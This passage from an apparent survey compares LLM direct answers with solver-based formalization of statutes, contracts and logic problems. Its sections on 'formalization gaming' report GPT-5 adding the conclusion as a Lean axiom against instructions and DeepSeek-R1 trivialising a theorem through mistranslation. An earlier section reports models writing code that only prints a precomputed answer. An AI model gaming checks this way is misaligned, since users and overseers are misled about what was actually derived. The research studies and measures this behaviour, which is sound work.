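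*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) separates translation from solving more cleanly. The model writes a formal plan, either a Python program for maths problems or a set of logical specifications for logic problems. Either the model or an external tool then works out the answer from the plan. Averaged across models, the tool did much better, even when the model reasoned step by step. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) concludes that there is little reason to use language models for deduction from formal hypotheses, since a solver gives sound predictions from those hypotheses.

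### When direct answers win

Outside law, the best recent evidence for leaving out the solver comes from a different arrangement, in which the model answers from the English without an encoding. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) gave six models four kinds of problem: finding a free slot in several calendars, planning a trip by direct flights, meeting friends around a city, and logic grid puzzles. Each model either stated a solution or wrote Python or Z3 code to compute one, with up to five rounds of revision. The team wrote out the scheduling and travel constraints formally by hand, and counted a plan as correct if it met all of them.

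According to the abstract, stating the solution directly worked better than writing a program in 15 of the 24 pairings of model and problem type (the breakdown in the text adds up to 16). Stronger models gained more from answering directly. Direct solutions were better in 12 of 16 pairings for reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering, and in 4 of 8 for the others. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 32B, did better writing programs. Direct answers were consistently better on trip planning, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with code on problems about meeting friends.

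Amonkar and colleagues found that problem size did not clearly favour either programs or direct answers. In 10 of 12 pairings, the models' Python programs solved the most constrained fifth of problems at less than half the rate of the least constrained fifth, and direct answers also got much worse. One would have expected programs to cope better with large problems, because the work of writing out the constraints grows roughly in proportion to the problem's length, and the solver can handle the exponential growth in possible solutions.

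Syntax errors were rare in these experiments, and revision removed most of them, which weakens one of the original reasons for replacing the solver. Most semantic errors came from constraints the model stated wrongly, for example by treating a start time as an end time. Some programs contained no constraints at all. The model had worked out a plan in its chain of thought and written code that only printed it. The output of such a program may be correct, but running the program derives nothing. This is scope laundering in the broad sense, and checking only whether the code ran would miss it.

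### Tax, housing and baggage fees

The 2026 work on statutes gives a more detailed picture. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, ran twelve models on SARA, the set of US tax cases. In the direct arrangement, the model read the statutes and the case and answered. In the other, it translated the case and the question into Prolog, and the engine combined them with SARA's human-written encoding of the statutes. Some of the results, in percent correct:

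| Model | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, Prolog | Tax owed, direct | Tax owed, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 41.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 82.3 |

For all twelve models, direct answers score higher on whether a statement about a case is true, while Prolog scores higher on the exact amount of tax. Using Prolog raises GPT-4o's score on amounts by 72 points but GPT-5.1's by only one, so a stronger model loses much less accuracy by doing the arithmetic itself.

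Models may do better answering directly than with Prolog partly because they have memorized SARA, which has been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording among close paraphrases, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded far more often than chance. They then changed numbers in both the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly but stayed at 95% with Prolog. Not all weaker models showed this pattern. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 80% to 84% when it answered directly and fell from 94% to 84% with Prolog. On questions that need no calculation, rewording the cases made little difference, and most models still did better without Prolog.

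These tests may make Prolog look somewhat better than it is. The false statements in the altered cases give tax amounts within about 5% of the correct one, which makes them harder to reject even for a model with no memory of SARA. The new answer key also comes from running the human-written code for the statutes, which the Prolog arrangement uses too. If that code differs from the English, direct answers lose points for following the English.

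Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, removed the human encoding, so the model had to translate the statute as well as the facts. They report results for eight general-purpose models on small sets of hard cases, between 28 and 80 per subject. Neither arrangement won throughout:

- On airline baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2% directly, 5.7% with Prolog, and 85.8% with Prolog after seeing worked examples.
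- On state housing law, Prolog beat direct answers for all eight models. Their direct scores ranged from 17 to 32, and their Prolog scores from 33 to 47. (These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on the "yes" and "no" cases.)
- On yes-or-no tax questions, direct answers won for seven of the eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 directly and at most 43.9 with Prolog.
- On tax amounts, the models split. GPT-5.1 rose from 15.9% to 44.0% with Prolog, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41.2% to 21.9%.

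Many of the 95% intervals extend 10 to 19 points either side, so only the large differences are informative. Still, the split results on tax amounts differ from the other study's, in which Prolog helped every model. The cases here are harder, but the lack of a human encoding is probably also part of the reason.

Dou and colleagues count a program that doesn't run as a wrong answer, which penalizes Prolog for the fragility that simulation is meant to avoid. But low-level programming bugs made up at most 7% of the failures they analysed in tax, airline and housing cases, though the share was 23% to 42% in immigration appeals. More often, the program ran but contained the wrong rule or the wrong facts.

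*Imprompt* (2026) tested a stepwise program made of prompts, without Prolog. On the 276 yes-or-no tax cases, a majority vote across three models was right 59.1% of the time with this program and 52.9% with direct questions. Some of the benefit of formal structure may therefore not need a solver, though both scores are low.

### Probably right, or derived

The main reply to this view, as with the contract study, is that a score against an answer key supports the claim "this answer is probably right" but not "this answer follows from the encoding". Wang and colleagues point out that Feng, Xu, Li and their colleagues did not test whether the gains in accuracy came with a loss of faithfulness to what a solver would return.

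A higher score than the solver's is in fact evidence that some of the answers do not follow from the encoding. Suppose a model and a solver work from the same encodings, and the model is right in a share *m* of cases and the solver in a share *s*. Every case on which they agree adds the same amount to both scores. The whole difference between *m* and *s* must therefore come from cases on which they disagree:

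    share of disagreements  ≥  |m − s|

Chen and colleagues' best simulation and Logic-LM may not have used the same ProntoQA programs. If they did, they gave different answers to at least 74 of the 500 questions (14.8%), and the simulation's 74 extra correct answers did not follow from the programs. Two methods can also disagree when their scores are equal. If each is right on 80% of questions and they never fail on the same one, they disagree on 40%.

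A model that writes out a valid proof has derived its conclusion whether or not Z3 ran, just as mathematicians derived things long before there were solvers. LoGiPT and symbolic chain-of-thought at least produce steps, while a model that immediately answers "unsatisfiable" does not. If a simple program confirms that each step follows from the formulas and earlier steps, the result is as well supported as a solver's. That support comes from the check, however, and the accuracy figures for these methods do not show how many of their correct answers would pass it.

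The weaker claim is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a tax exemption applies may reasonably prefer Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers, which score 94.9%, to its answers through Prolog, which score 86.8%, provided that the cases resemble SARA's. The model avoids scope laundering if it presents its direct answer as its reading of the statute.

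## The view that the translation into logic is the weaker link

A solver computes what follows from whatever formulas it receives. If a language model has already reached a conclusion about a contract informally, it can build that conclusion into the formulas. The solver will then derive the conclusion correctly, even though it came from informal judgment. People who stress this problem think the translation into logic deserves more suspicion than the deduction. Wang and colleagues, who favor running the solver, agree at least in part, since they call autoformalization the primary bottleneck.

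### A conclusion added as a premise

Much of the evidence comes from Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A Lean file may contain axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and theorems, which need one. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. Let H again be the hypothesis about the disclosure clause, that the recipient uses confidential information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Two lines are enough to "prove" it:

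    axiom h : H
    theorem goal : H := h

The first line asserts H. The second states H as a theorem and gives h as its proof. The kernel accepts the proof because H follows from H, and the proof doesn't use the contract clause.

The same trick works with Z3. If a language model adds H to the encoding of the clause, the entailment check tests whether P ∧ H ∧ ¬H is satisfiable. It isn't, so the label becomes entailment, although the clause alone gives neutral. A consistency check doesn't catch this, because P and H can both be true.

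A single predicate that stands for two ideas is harder to notice than an axiom that repeats the conclusion, which anyone who reads the file will see. Suppose the model translates both "the purpose for which the other party disclosed it" and "a purpose stated in the agreement" as Permitted(x, p). P and H are then the same formula, so the entailment is immediate and needs no extra axiom. The shared predicate hides the assumption that the two kinds of purpose coincide. Models could do this in the stage of the contract study where they matched expressions with the same meaning.

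### Kinds of translation error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort translation errors into four groups. The examples here are invented:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A formula misstates its sentence, for instance through a wrong quantifier, connective, negation or predicate | "Every copy goes back" becomes "some copy goes back" |
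| Fabrication | An axiom has no source in the text, and may even state the conclusion | The encoding adds "the recipient may keep an archive copy" |
| Omission | A premise is missing, or a condition inside one | "If asked, the recipient returns all copies" loses "if asked" |
| Contradiction | The axioms cannot all be true | The recipient returned every copy and kept one |

They took the first group from research on single sentences, including an analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students. They added the other three because a model that writes a whole set of axioms can go wrong in more ways.

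If the encoding lacks a premise, fewer conclusions follow, and the solver tends to return "neutral". But if a rule lacks one of its conditions, it applies too widely and more conclusions follow. Kim and colleagues use "formalization gaming" for errors that let a proof succeed where a faithful encoding would have blocked it. Their definition depends only on the outcome, not on the model's intentions.

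### Testing for gaming

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this, using 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, which tests multi-step reasoning. The model had to turn English premises into Lean axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. The answers "true", "false" and "uncertain" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. When code failed to compile, the model received the error messages and could revise it. The team ran every condition three times.

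In the unified arrangement, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass, under one of three conditions:

- Baseline: the model chose its own answer, after seeing three worked examples.
- Directed: the model had to prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false".
- Nudged: this was the directed condition with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without an example of reporting failure.

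The directed and nudged conditions offer a simple test of whether a model's encodings are faithful. If the premises are consistent, a faithful encoding can support at most one of the two targets, so a model that proves both has used at least one unfaithful encoding.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the unified arrangement. In the baseline condition, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and when they answered "true" or "false" they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When the prompt asked for a proof of the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. Depending on the model and condition, they proved both targets for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, but most of those problems were faulty. In one story, James both works and does not work in the lab, a contradiction from which any conclusion follows. After the team removed eight faulty problems, at most four double proofs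 remained per model and condition. On Multi-LogiEval there were 3 to 11 double proofs, for reasons that included ambiguous questions and unfaithful encodings.

The team also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the encodings behind 124 wrong answers from the unified runs, and it classified 95 (77%) as faithful. This offers only limited reassurance, because a proved answer cannot be wrong if the encoding is faithful, the proof is valid and the answer key is right. Each of those 95 cases must therefore involve some other fault, such as a wrong key, inconsistent premises, a poorly worded question or an error by the judge, and the study has examples of all four.

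The hint had some effect. The judge found unfaithful encodings behind 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition (35%), compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions (16%). The most common fault was an axiom stating common knowledge that was not in the premises. Only two of the 29 unfaithful encodings contained the conclusion as an axiom.

### Separating translation from proof

One precaution is to finish the translation before anyone attempts a proof. In the two-stage arrangement, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. It then received this code with the original English and was instructed to replace the placeholder and change nothing else. Kim and colleagues call the axioms "locked", but this instruction was the only safeguard. The model returned the complete file, so it could still alter them.

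GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 two-stage runs. The team set aside two cases from faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge, 13 added facts with no basis, and 12 made the axioms contradictory. The judge classified two as faithful and the remaining two as mistranslations.

These added axioms look like a last resort. They came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others. Runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 attempts in the second stage, against 1.31 for the rest, which is consistent with GPT-5 first trying and failing to find a proof without one.

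DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two cases, yet it too became less accurate. Its wrong "true" or "false" answers on FOLIO rose from 20 in the baseline condition to 72 with two stages, and GPT-5's rose from 21 to 111. Kim and colleagues trace DeepSeek-R1's errors to the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. Comparing the two files cannot reveal these errors, since both contain the same wrong axiom. The team does not report how many mistranslations there were, so the evidence for how common they are is indirect.

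Case 177, from FOLIO, shows both models facing the same gap. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Getting from one to the other takes a bridging rule: if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, it won the most medals at that event. (The rule isn't trivial, as Tokyo also hosted the games in 1964.) GPT-5 kept place and event apart:

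    axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
    theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics

This translation is faithful, and the theorem does not follow from it. In the second stage, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, although the bridging rule would have been a smaller addition. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and described the axiom as illegitimate.

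DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise about Tokyo as a statement about the Olympics:

    axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
    theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic

Its reasoning trace includes the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded and DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", which matches the answer key. The benchmark therefore marks DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although only GPT-5's answer fits a faithful encoding. The judge did not flag DeepSeek-R1's translation.

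In another FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" with the predicate "Adores", as if Max admired the design instead of making it, and the judge missed this as well. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors, as well as false alarms about formulas logically equivalent to the correct ones. The automatic signals flag wrong answers, double proofs and altered axioms, so they can easily miss an unfaithful encoding that leads to the expected answer. The finding of "no evidence of systematic gaming" therefore does not rule out gaming.

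The two-stage result is limited because a model that noticed a bad translation in the second stage could not go back and correct it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the additions. They also tested only two models, and newer ones have since replaced both.

### Why an axiom list is less help in law

Mathematicians can partly guard against invented axioms because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large proof, written entirely by language-model agents, whose main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms of classical mathematics. Lean would have listed any invented axiom as a fourth. The list does not show whether the theorem is the intended one, so the team and an author of the original mathematical paper also traced the theorem's definitions by hand.

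When a contract is encoded in logic, every clause becomes an axiom. An invented permission would appear in the list of axioms in the same notation as the real clauses, so someone would have to compare each axiom with the contract to find it.

Wang and colleagues report invented axioms of this kind. In their example, the premise requires either party, if asked, to return "any and all materials" within some number of days. The hypothesis is that the recipient may retain some confidential information even after its return or destruction. The model's encoding added axioms about permissions, duties to return material and the survival of obligations after the agreement ends. None had a basis in the premise. They don't print the axioms, but one could, for example, let the recipient keep an archive copy. The hypothesis would then follow, and Z3 would correctly report entailment.

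Their prompt's request for explicit assumptions may have led the model to add some that the parties never made. If an added assumption is encoded as an axiom, the model's conclusion may well match Z3's, so the case isn't counted as scope laundering.

Wang and colleagues do not count the invented axioms, but their error figures give a rough idea of how common they are. When Z3 returns entailment for a pair that the annotators labelled neutral, either the encoding or the label is wrong. With every model, this was rarer than the opposite error, in which Z3 returned neutral for a pair labelled as entailment. On these contracts, encodings seem to lose support for a conclusion more often than they add support that the text lacks.

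### Nine encodings of the same law

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the GDPR (the data protection regulation), the AI Act and the directive on unfair contract terms. Statutes have no reference encodings to check against, so they compared the models' encodings with each other. Each encoding is a tree whose leaves are conditions to be assessed in a case. The branches combine these conditions with "and", "or" and their negations, and the root is a yes-or-no legal consequence.

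Their worked example uses a fictitious rule about keeping personal data. A controller may keep data if it has a legal basis (*b*) and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired (*p*) and that the person has requested erasure (*e*), without making clear whether one is enough. Encoding A treats either as sufficient, and encoding B requires both:

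    A:  b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
    B:  b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

The encodings disagree when *b* is true and exactly one of *p* and *e* is true. For example, if a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period has expired, and the patient has made no request, the hospital is allowed to keep the records under B but not under A.

For real provisions, a program has to find such cases. The models use different labels and levels of detail, so Claude Opus 4.6 first matches the parts of the trees that express the same legal concept. The deepest concepts that two trees share become the variables for comparing them. Z3, used here as a SAT solver (a solver for formulas with true-or-false variables), then looks for values on which the two trees give different results. The program reduces each case to the facts that force the disagreement, excludes it from the search, and repeats until no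 cases are left. Finally, Claude turns selected cases into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

Of the 360 pairs formed from the 90 encodings, 304 shared enough structure to compare meaningfully, and only about half of those were logically equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the others in 71% of their pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, though these percentages measure how unusual a model's encodings are, not how bad. Some pairs differed in a single pattern of facts, while one needed 58,283 patterns to cover its disagreements. Pairs with more shared structure did not disagree on fewer cases, so a reviewer can't infer that two encodings decide cases alike because they have similar structure.

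In one of the generated stories, about Article 5 of the AI Act, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The article prohibits such systems, but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four encodings treat the law-enforcement phrase as a separate exemption, so the system is allowed. Four others also require that the data were lawfully acquired, which makes the system prohibited. A solver would properly derive an answer from any of the eight, but if the law has only one answer here, four of those answers are wrong.

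Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. Under the directive on unfair terms, a seller who claims to have negotiated a standard term individually has to prove it. Kimi K2.5 encoded this burden of proof as an extra condition for protecting the consumer, so a gym's €500 cap on liability for injuries came out as not unfair. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, it came out as unfair. But GLM-5.1 and Kimi both wrongly defined an individually negotiated term, and comparing the two cannot expose an error they share.

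Vernie and Grabmair could measure how consistently Claude matched the trees but not how correctly, and an incorrect match could create or hide a disagreement. The models also received each article without the related provisions and guidance that a lawyer would consult, which may have caused some of the bad readings.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes often attach exceptions to a rule and then exceptions to those exceptions, as in the tax exemption for selling a home. An encoding that drops the last exception still runs and gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (not the team that studied solver simulation) call this silent scope omission in *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026). Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items from Chinese law, US tax law, the GDPR and company policies, including English translations of some Chinese provisions as separate items.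 Models must mark the passages that state rules, conditions and exceptions, and link each exception to what it overrides.

Here is how well the links matched those of legally trained annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing links:

| Model | No exception | One level | Exceptions to exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
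| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The models had much less trouble finding the relevant words. The source text supported about 79% of the passages that GPT-5.2 cited, but its links scored only 0.22 overall, so a reviewer who checks only the citations would get too favourable an impression. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in the table to nesting rather than text length. They also compared 500 Chinese provisions with their official English translations, and the models often produced differently structured trees for the two versions of the same provision.

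The low scores do not mean that most encoded statutes would give wrong answers. The scoring is strict, and even the annotators initially agreed on the exact pattern of links only 65.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not run a solver on the trees, but they added trees to prompts for legal questions, with mixed results. On the English benchmark LegalBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 37.8% to 42.0%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.7% to 41.1%. Where the answer depended on an exception that applied to the facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 6 points and GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.

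Careful people also miss translation errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to have a model translate short rules into code. The people involved accepted three wrong translations and discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. One program, about a satellite and the space station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude.

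### What the solver still contributes

This evidence shows that running a solver is not enough to support a conclusion about a legal text, but it does not show that the run is unnecessary. If the encoding is faulty, a model that states the result without running the solver starts from the same faulty formulas and may also reason badly from them.

A written encoding also makes some bad assumptions easier to find. Kim and colleagues detected GPT-5's added axioms by using simple rules to compare two files. Vernie and Grabmair could list disagreements because each encoding had a definite result for every combination of facts. Other researchers translate formulas back into English and compare the result with the source. These methods miss some bad assumptions, as Case 177 shows, but they can't check an assumption at all if the model doesn't write it down.

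Whether translation is the *weaker* link is less certain. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers lack a standard way to evaluate translations, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable. Translation also seems to be becoming less of a weak link, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean. One agent built for the task produced code that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two model judges both considered the meaning correct for only 57.7%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a single judge accepted 83% each, and a review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge.

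Neither model appears in the legal studies, so their encodings of contracts and statutes may be better than those described here. However, legal statements often lack the agreed definitions that mathematical statements usually have. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) found that failures came mostly from choices about abstraction, and less from faulty logic. A better model should drop fewer exceptions. It would still have to choose a reading of the law-enforcement exemption in Article 5, on which the European Commission and civil-society groups differ, and decide which unwritten rules of contract law to encode.

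## The view that a solver's answer is not the legal answer

Courts read contracts together with rules that no clause states. Wang and colleagues point out that people normally understand that a contractual duty does not require anything illegal, whether or not the contract says so. Suppose a clause requires the recipient to return all documents within ten days, and a court then orders the recipient to preserve them as evidence. A solver given only the clause derives that the recipient must return the documents. A lawyer would advise keeping them, relying on a norm that the encoding lacks.

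On this view, disagreeing with the solver does not by itself count against a language model, because the model may have supplied the premise that a court would supply. Wang and Gilpin accept much of this. They describe legal interpretation and formal logic as different modes of reasoning rather than different levels of rigor, and say that a legally sound conclusion can be formally invalid.

### Open texture and exceptions

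The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the general words in rules have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban covers a child's electric toy car. An official who has to decide will consider what the ban is for. If an encoding makes Vehicle(toy) true or false, the solver repeats the encoder's decision. If the encoding leaves it open, the solver returns "neutral", which correctly reflects the word's open texture but doesn't tell the official whether to allow the toy.

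Hart had also written in 1949 that legal concepts are defeasible. An offer, an acceptance and a payment usually make a binding contract, but there are exceptions, such as fraud and duress, and nobody can list them all in advance. Giovanni Sartor's *Legal Reasoning* (2005) treats such reasoning as a normal part of law.

First-order logic handles exceptions badly. If P entails H, then P together with any further formula also entails H, since every world that satisfies the larger set satisfies P. Adding the court order to the encoding therefore cannot withdraw the conclusion that the recipient must return the documents. The order can only contradict that conclusion, and an inconsistent encoding entails everything. Someone has to write the exception into the rule. Prolog and Catala handle exceptions better, but only those that someone has written down.

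In 2015, Antonino Rotolo, Guido Governatori and Giovanni Sartor applied defeasible logic to legal interpretation. In their approach, "this text ought to be read this way" is a conclusion that arguments can support or attack, and further arguments may settle the conflict. So the objection is to treating a single encoding as if it were the law, not to formal methods as such.

Mireille Hildebrandt (2018) and Laurence Diver (2021) worry that law loses flexibility when it becomes code. People can dispute what a written rule means before anyone applies it, but software applies one reading immediately. This concern applies more to a system that blocks payments than to a solver that reports to a lawyer. Hildebrandt's article is also about statistical prediction, so it gives little support for trusting a language model's reading over a solver's.

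### Relabelling ContractNLI

The contract study offers a measurement of the gap. When Wang and colleagues relabelled pairs from ContractNLI under the strict definitions, 109 labels changed:

| Old label | Became neutral | Became entailment | Became contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 71 | – | 1 |
| Contradiction | 18 | 1 | – |
| Neutral | – | 14 | 4 |

That is 27% of the 400 pairs they say they relabelled, but their totals for the three labels add up to 500, which would make it 22%.

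Wang and Gilpin say that the shifts "are not errors", because the old conclusions rest on background knowledge that isn't in the text but that a lawyer may reasonably use. The old labels are answers to a different question. In *LegalBench* (2023), which reuses the data, the task is to decide whether an excerpt supports an assertion about its legal effect, and background law is relevant to that.

This explanation works for the 89 labels that became neutral. It doesn't work for the other 20, since a stricter standard can remove conclusions but shouldn't add or reverse them. For those pairs, one set of annotators probably made a mistake or read the English differently.

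Even the 89 may not all involve legal knowledge. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, judged each hypothesis against the whole contract, while Wang and colleagues used a short premise. Koreeda and Manning describe a clause that gives access only to the recipient's "Representatives". The contract's definition of that word, perhaps several pages earlier, determines whether the recipient may share information with outside advisers. The clause on disclosure purposes may come from an agreement that lists the purposes in its first paragraph. In such cases the missing premise is a fact about the document, and a longer encoding would include it.

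Lawyers did not produce the old labels either, although Wang and Gilpin credit "legally trained annotators". Koreeda and Manning report that a computational linguist did most of the work with two hired online workers, and that paralegals reviewed the 17 hypotheses. The labels show how careful readers understand contracts, which is close to legal interpretation but not the same.

The new labels needed judgment too. The 81% agreement between the two annotators amounts to a Cohen's kappa of 0.627. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

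    κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two people would agree if they assigned labels at random but in their usual proportions. The reported figures imply that it was about 49%, which is high because so many pairs are neutral. The annotators therefore achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over chance, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale. Most of their disagreements were over entailment versus neutral, which is also where most of the relabelling happened.

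One reason is that the strict definitions apply to formulas, and the annotators were applying them to English. Their guidelines give an example in which "the company must disclose" entails "the company may disclose". Nobody would quarrel with that, but if the encoding has one predicate for duties and another for permissions, the entailment needs a further premise:

    ∀x (Must(x) → May(x))

No clause states it. The guidelines also tell annotators to check that a hypothesis stays within the "reasonable implications" of the premise. So the strict labels already allow bridging assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, and where to stop allowing them is partly a matter of convention.

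Wang and colleagues added variants that they call minimal pairs. In the pair about verbally conveyed and recorded information, the hypothesis about speech is neutral only because the clause does not state that speech is a form of disclosure. A defender of the legal reading can fairly answer that speech is a core case of disclosure, and that anyone who knows English already has the premise. The study reports no separate scores for these pairs, so it is unclear how well the models distinguished the two items in each pair.

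It also doesn't test whether the models' answers were good legal readings where they differed from Z3's. Wang and Gilpin suggest that the best models succeed by imitating legal interpretation, but this fits poorly with the scoring. A model that read the 71 relabelled pairs as the original annotators did would have been marked wrong on all of them. Comparing the mismatches with the original labels would be a better test, but neither paper reports that comparison.

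### Stating the assumption

People who insist on solver runs can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a lawyer's inference may be sound, but that an answer should mark it as resting on an assumption. Lawyers already do this in formal opinion letters, which usually list the assumptions behind the advice. For example, "The recipient may not use the list outside the agreement's purposes, assuming that the agreement states why you disclosed it" is good advice. It would be false to say that the clause entails this restriction, and doing so would hide the assumption, which is the one thing the client could check by opening the contract.

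Deciding which assumptions to list is difficult. If legal conclusions are defeasible, each one depends on an endless series of assumptions, such as that nobody committed fraud and that the signatory had authority. A practical compromise is to list only the premises that the conclusion depends on but the encoding omits.

A legal argument may depend on many unstated premises. *VeriCoT* checks a model's chain of thought by translating each step into logic and, where a step doesn't follow, having a model state the premise it seems to depend on. On questions from SARA, 15.2% of the chains passed with these added premises and only 0.6% without them. Most chains failed either way, so missing premises were not the only obstacle. Depending on the data set, a language model acting as judge found 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises acceptable but only 77% to 81% necessary, so a reviewer would waste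 some time on assumptions that the conclusion didn't need.

### Computing the missing assumption

Both 2026 papers propose a search for the smallest assumption that would settle a neutral case, but neither reports results. In Wang and Gilpin's version, the program prompts the lawyer to say whether contract law or the context establishes the assumption.

Logicians call such a search abduction. Reynolds, Barbosa and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Abduction via Enumerative Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give the conditions. For a premise P and hypothesis H, an assumption A settles the case as entailment if:

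- P ∧ A ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so that H follows once A is added.
- P ∧ A is satisfiable, so that A doesn't contradict the text.

To settle it as contradiction, H replaces ¬H in the first condition.

Their basic procedure tries candidate formulas one at a time. In their example, the axiom is y ≥ 0 and the goal is x + y + z ≥ 0. The first candidate, x ≥ 0, fails because the values x = 0, y = 0, z = −1 satisfy it and the axiom but not the goal. The program keeps these values and uses them to reject later candidates without calling the solver. The candidate y < 0 passes the first condition only because it contradicts the axiom, so the second condition rules it out. The ninth candidate, x + z ≥ 0, passes both conditions.

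For the disclosure clause, P says that the recipient uses confidential information only for purposes of disclosure, and H says that it does so only for purposes stated in the agreement. The gap is a purpose of disclosure that the agreement doesn't state. This formula closes it:

    A:   ∀x ∀p ((C(x) ∧ D(x, p)) → S(p))

In English, the agreement states every purpose for which the other party disclosed confidential information. As with the earlier bridging assumption B, D(x, p) now implies S(p), so no world satisfies P ∧ A ∧ ¬H. The customer list, used to evaluate a merger that the agreement does mention, satisfies P ∧ A, so both conditions hold.

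H also meets both conditions. P ∧ H ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, and P ∧ H is satisfiable because the pair is neutral. A program that looks only for a short assumption may therefore return H, which just repeats the client's original question to the lawyer. *Why not?* (2025), a study of abduction in knowledge bases, describes a similar case in which the statement to be explained counts as its own explanation and no explanation is smaller.

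Looking for the logically weakest assumption, which Reynolds and colleagues consider ideal, doesn't help on its own. Any A that meets the first condition implies P → H, so P → H is always the weakest assumption. But it only means "if the clause holds, the hypothesis holds", which is the point in dispute.

Restricting the vocabulary works better. Reynolds and colleagues let the user supply a grammar that limits which formulas the program may try. If the grammar leaves out U, the predicate for use, the program cannot write H or P → H as they stand. A is then the weakest assumption available, because any assumption that closes the gap without mentioning use implies A. If such an assumption is true in some world, it stays true when we change that world so that the recipient uses each item for exactly the purposes of its disclosure. P is also true in the changed world, so H must be true there,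 which means that the agreement states every purpose for which the other party disclosed confidential information, and this is A.

A lawyer who rejects A has therefore rejected every assumption of this sort. None of these assumptions could produce a contradiction either, because a recipient who uses nothing satisfies both P and H, so the answer stays neutral. Rejecting a stronger assumption would rule out less. B, for example, covers all information, not only confidential information. If the other party also handed out public brochures for a trade fair that the agreement never mentions, a lawyer would have to reject B even though A might be true.

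Wang and Gilpin do not specify whether "minimal" means the fewest formulas, the shortest or the weakest. They suggest that many or complex assumptions indicate real interpretive difficulty. This may often be true, but the number of assumptions depends on how they are written, since "and" can join any number of formulas into one, and two companies could spend years in court over a one-line assumption like A.

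The solver *cvc5* already offers abduction alongside satisfiability checks, and Galois' *Proof Assistance and Repair in Crux* describes using this feature to suggest assumptions that would make a failed software proof succeed. Quantified formulas like those in the contract study are harder, because the search for assumptions relies on satisfiability checks that may not finish.

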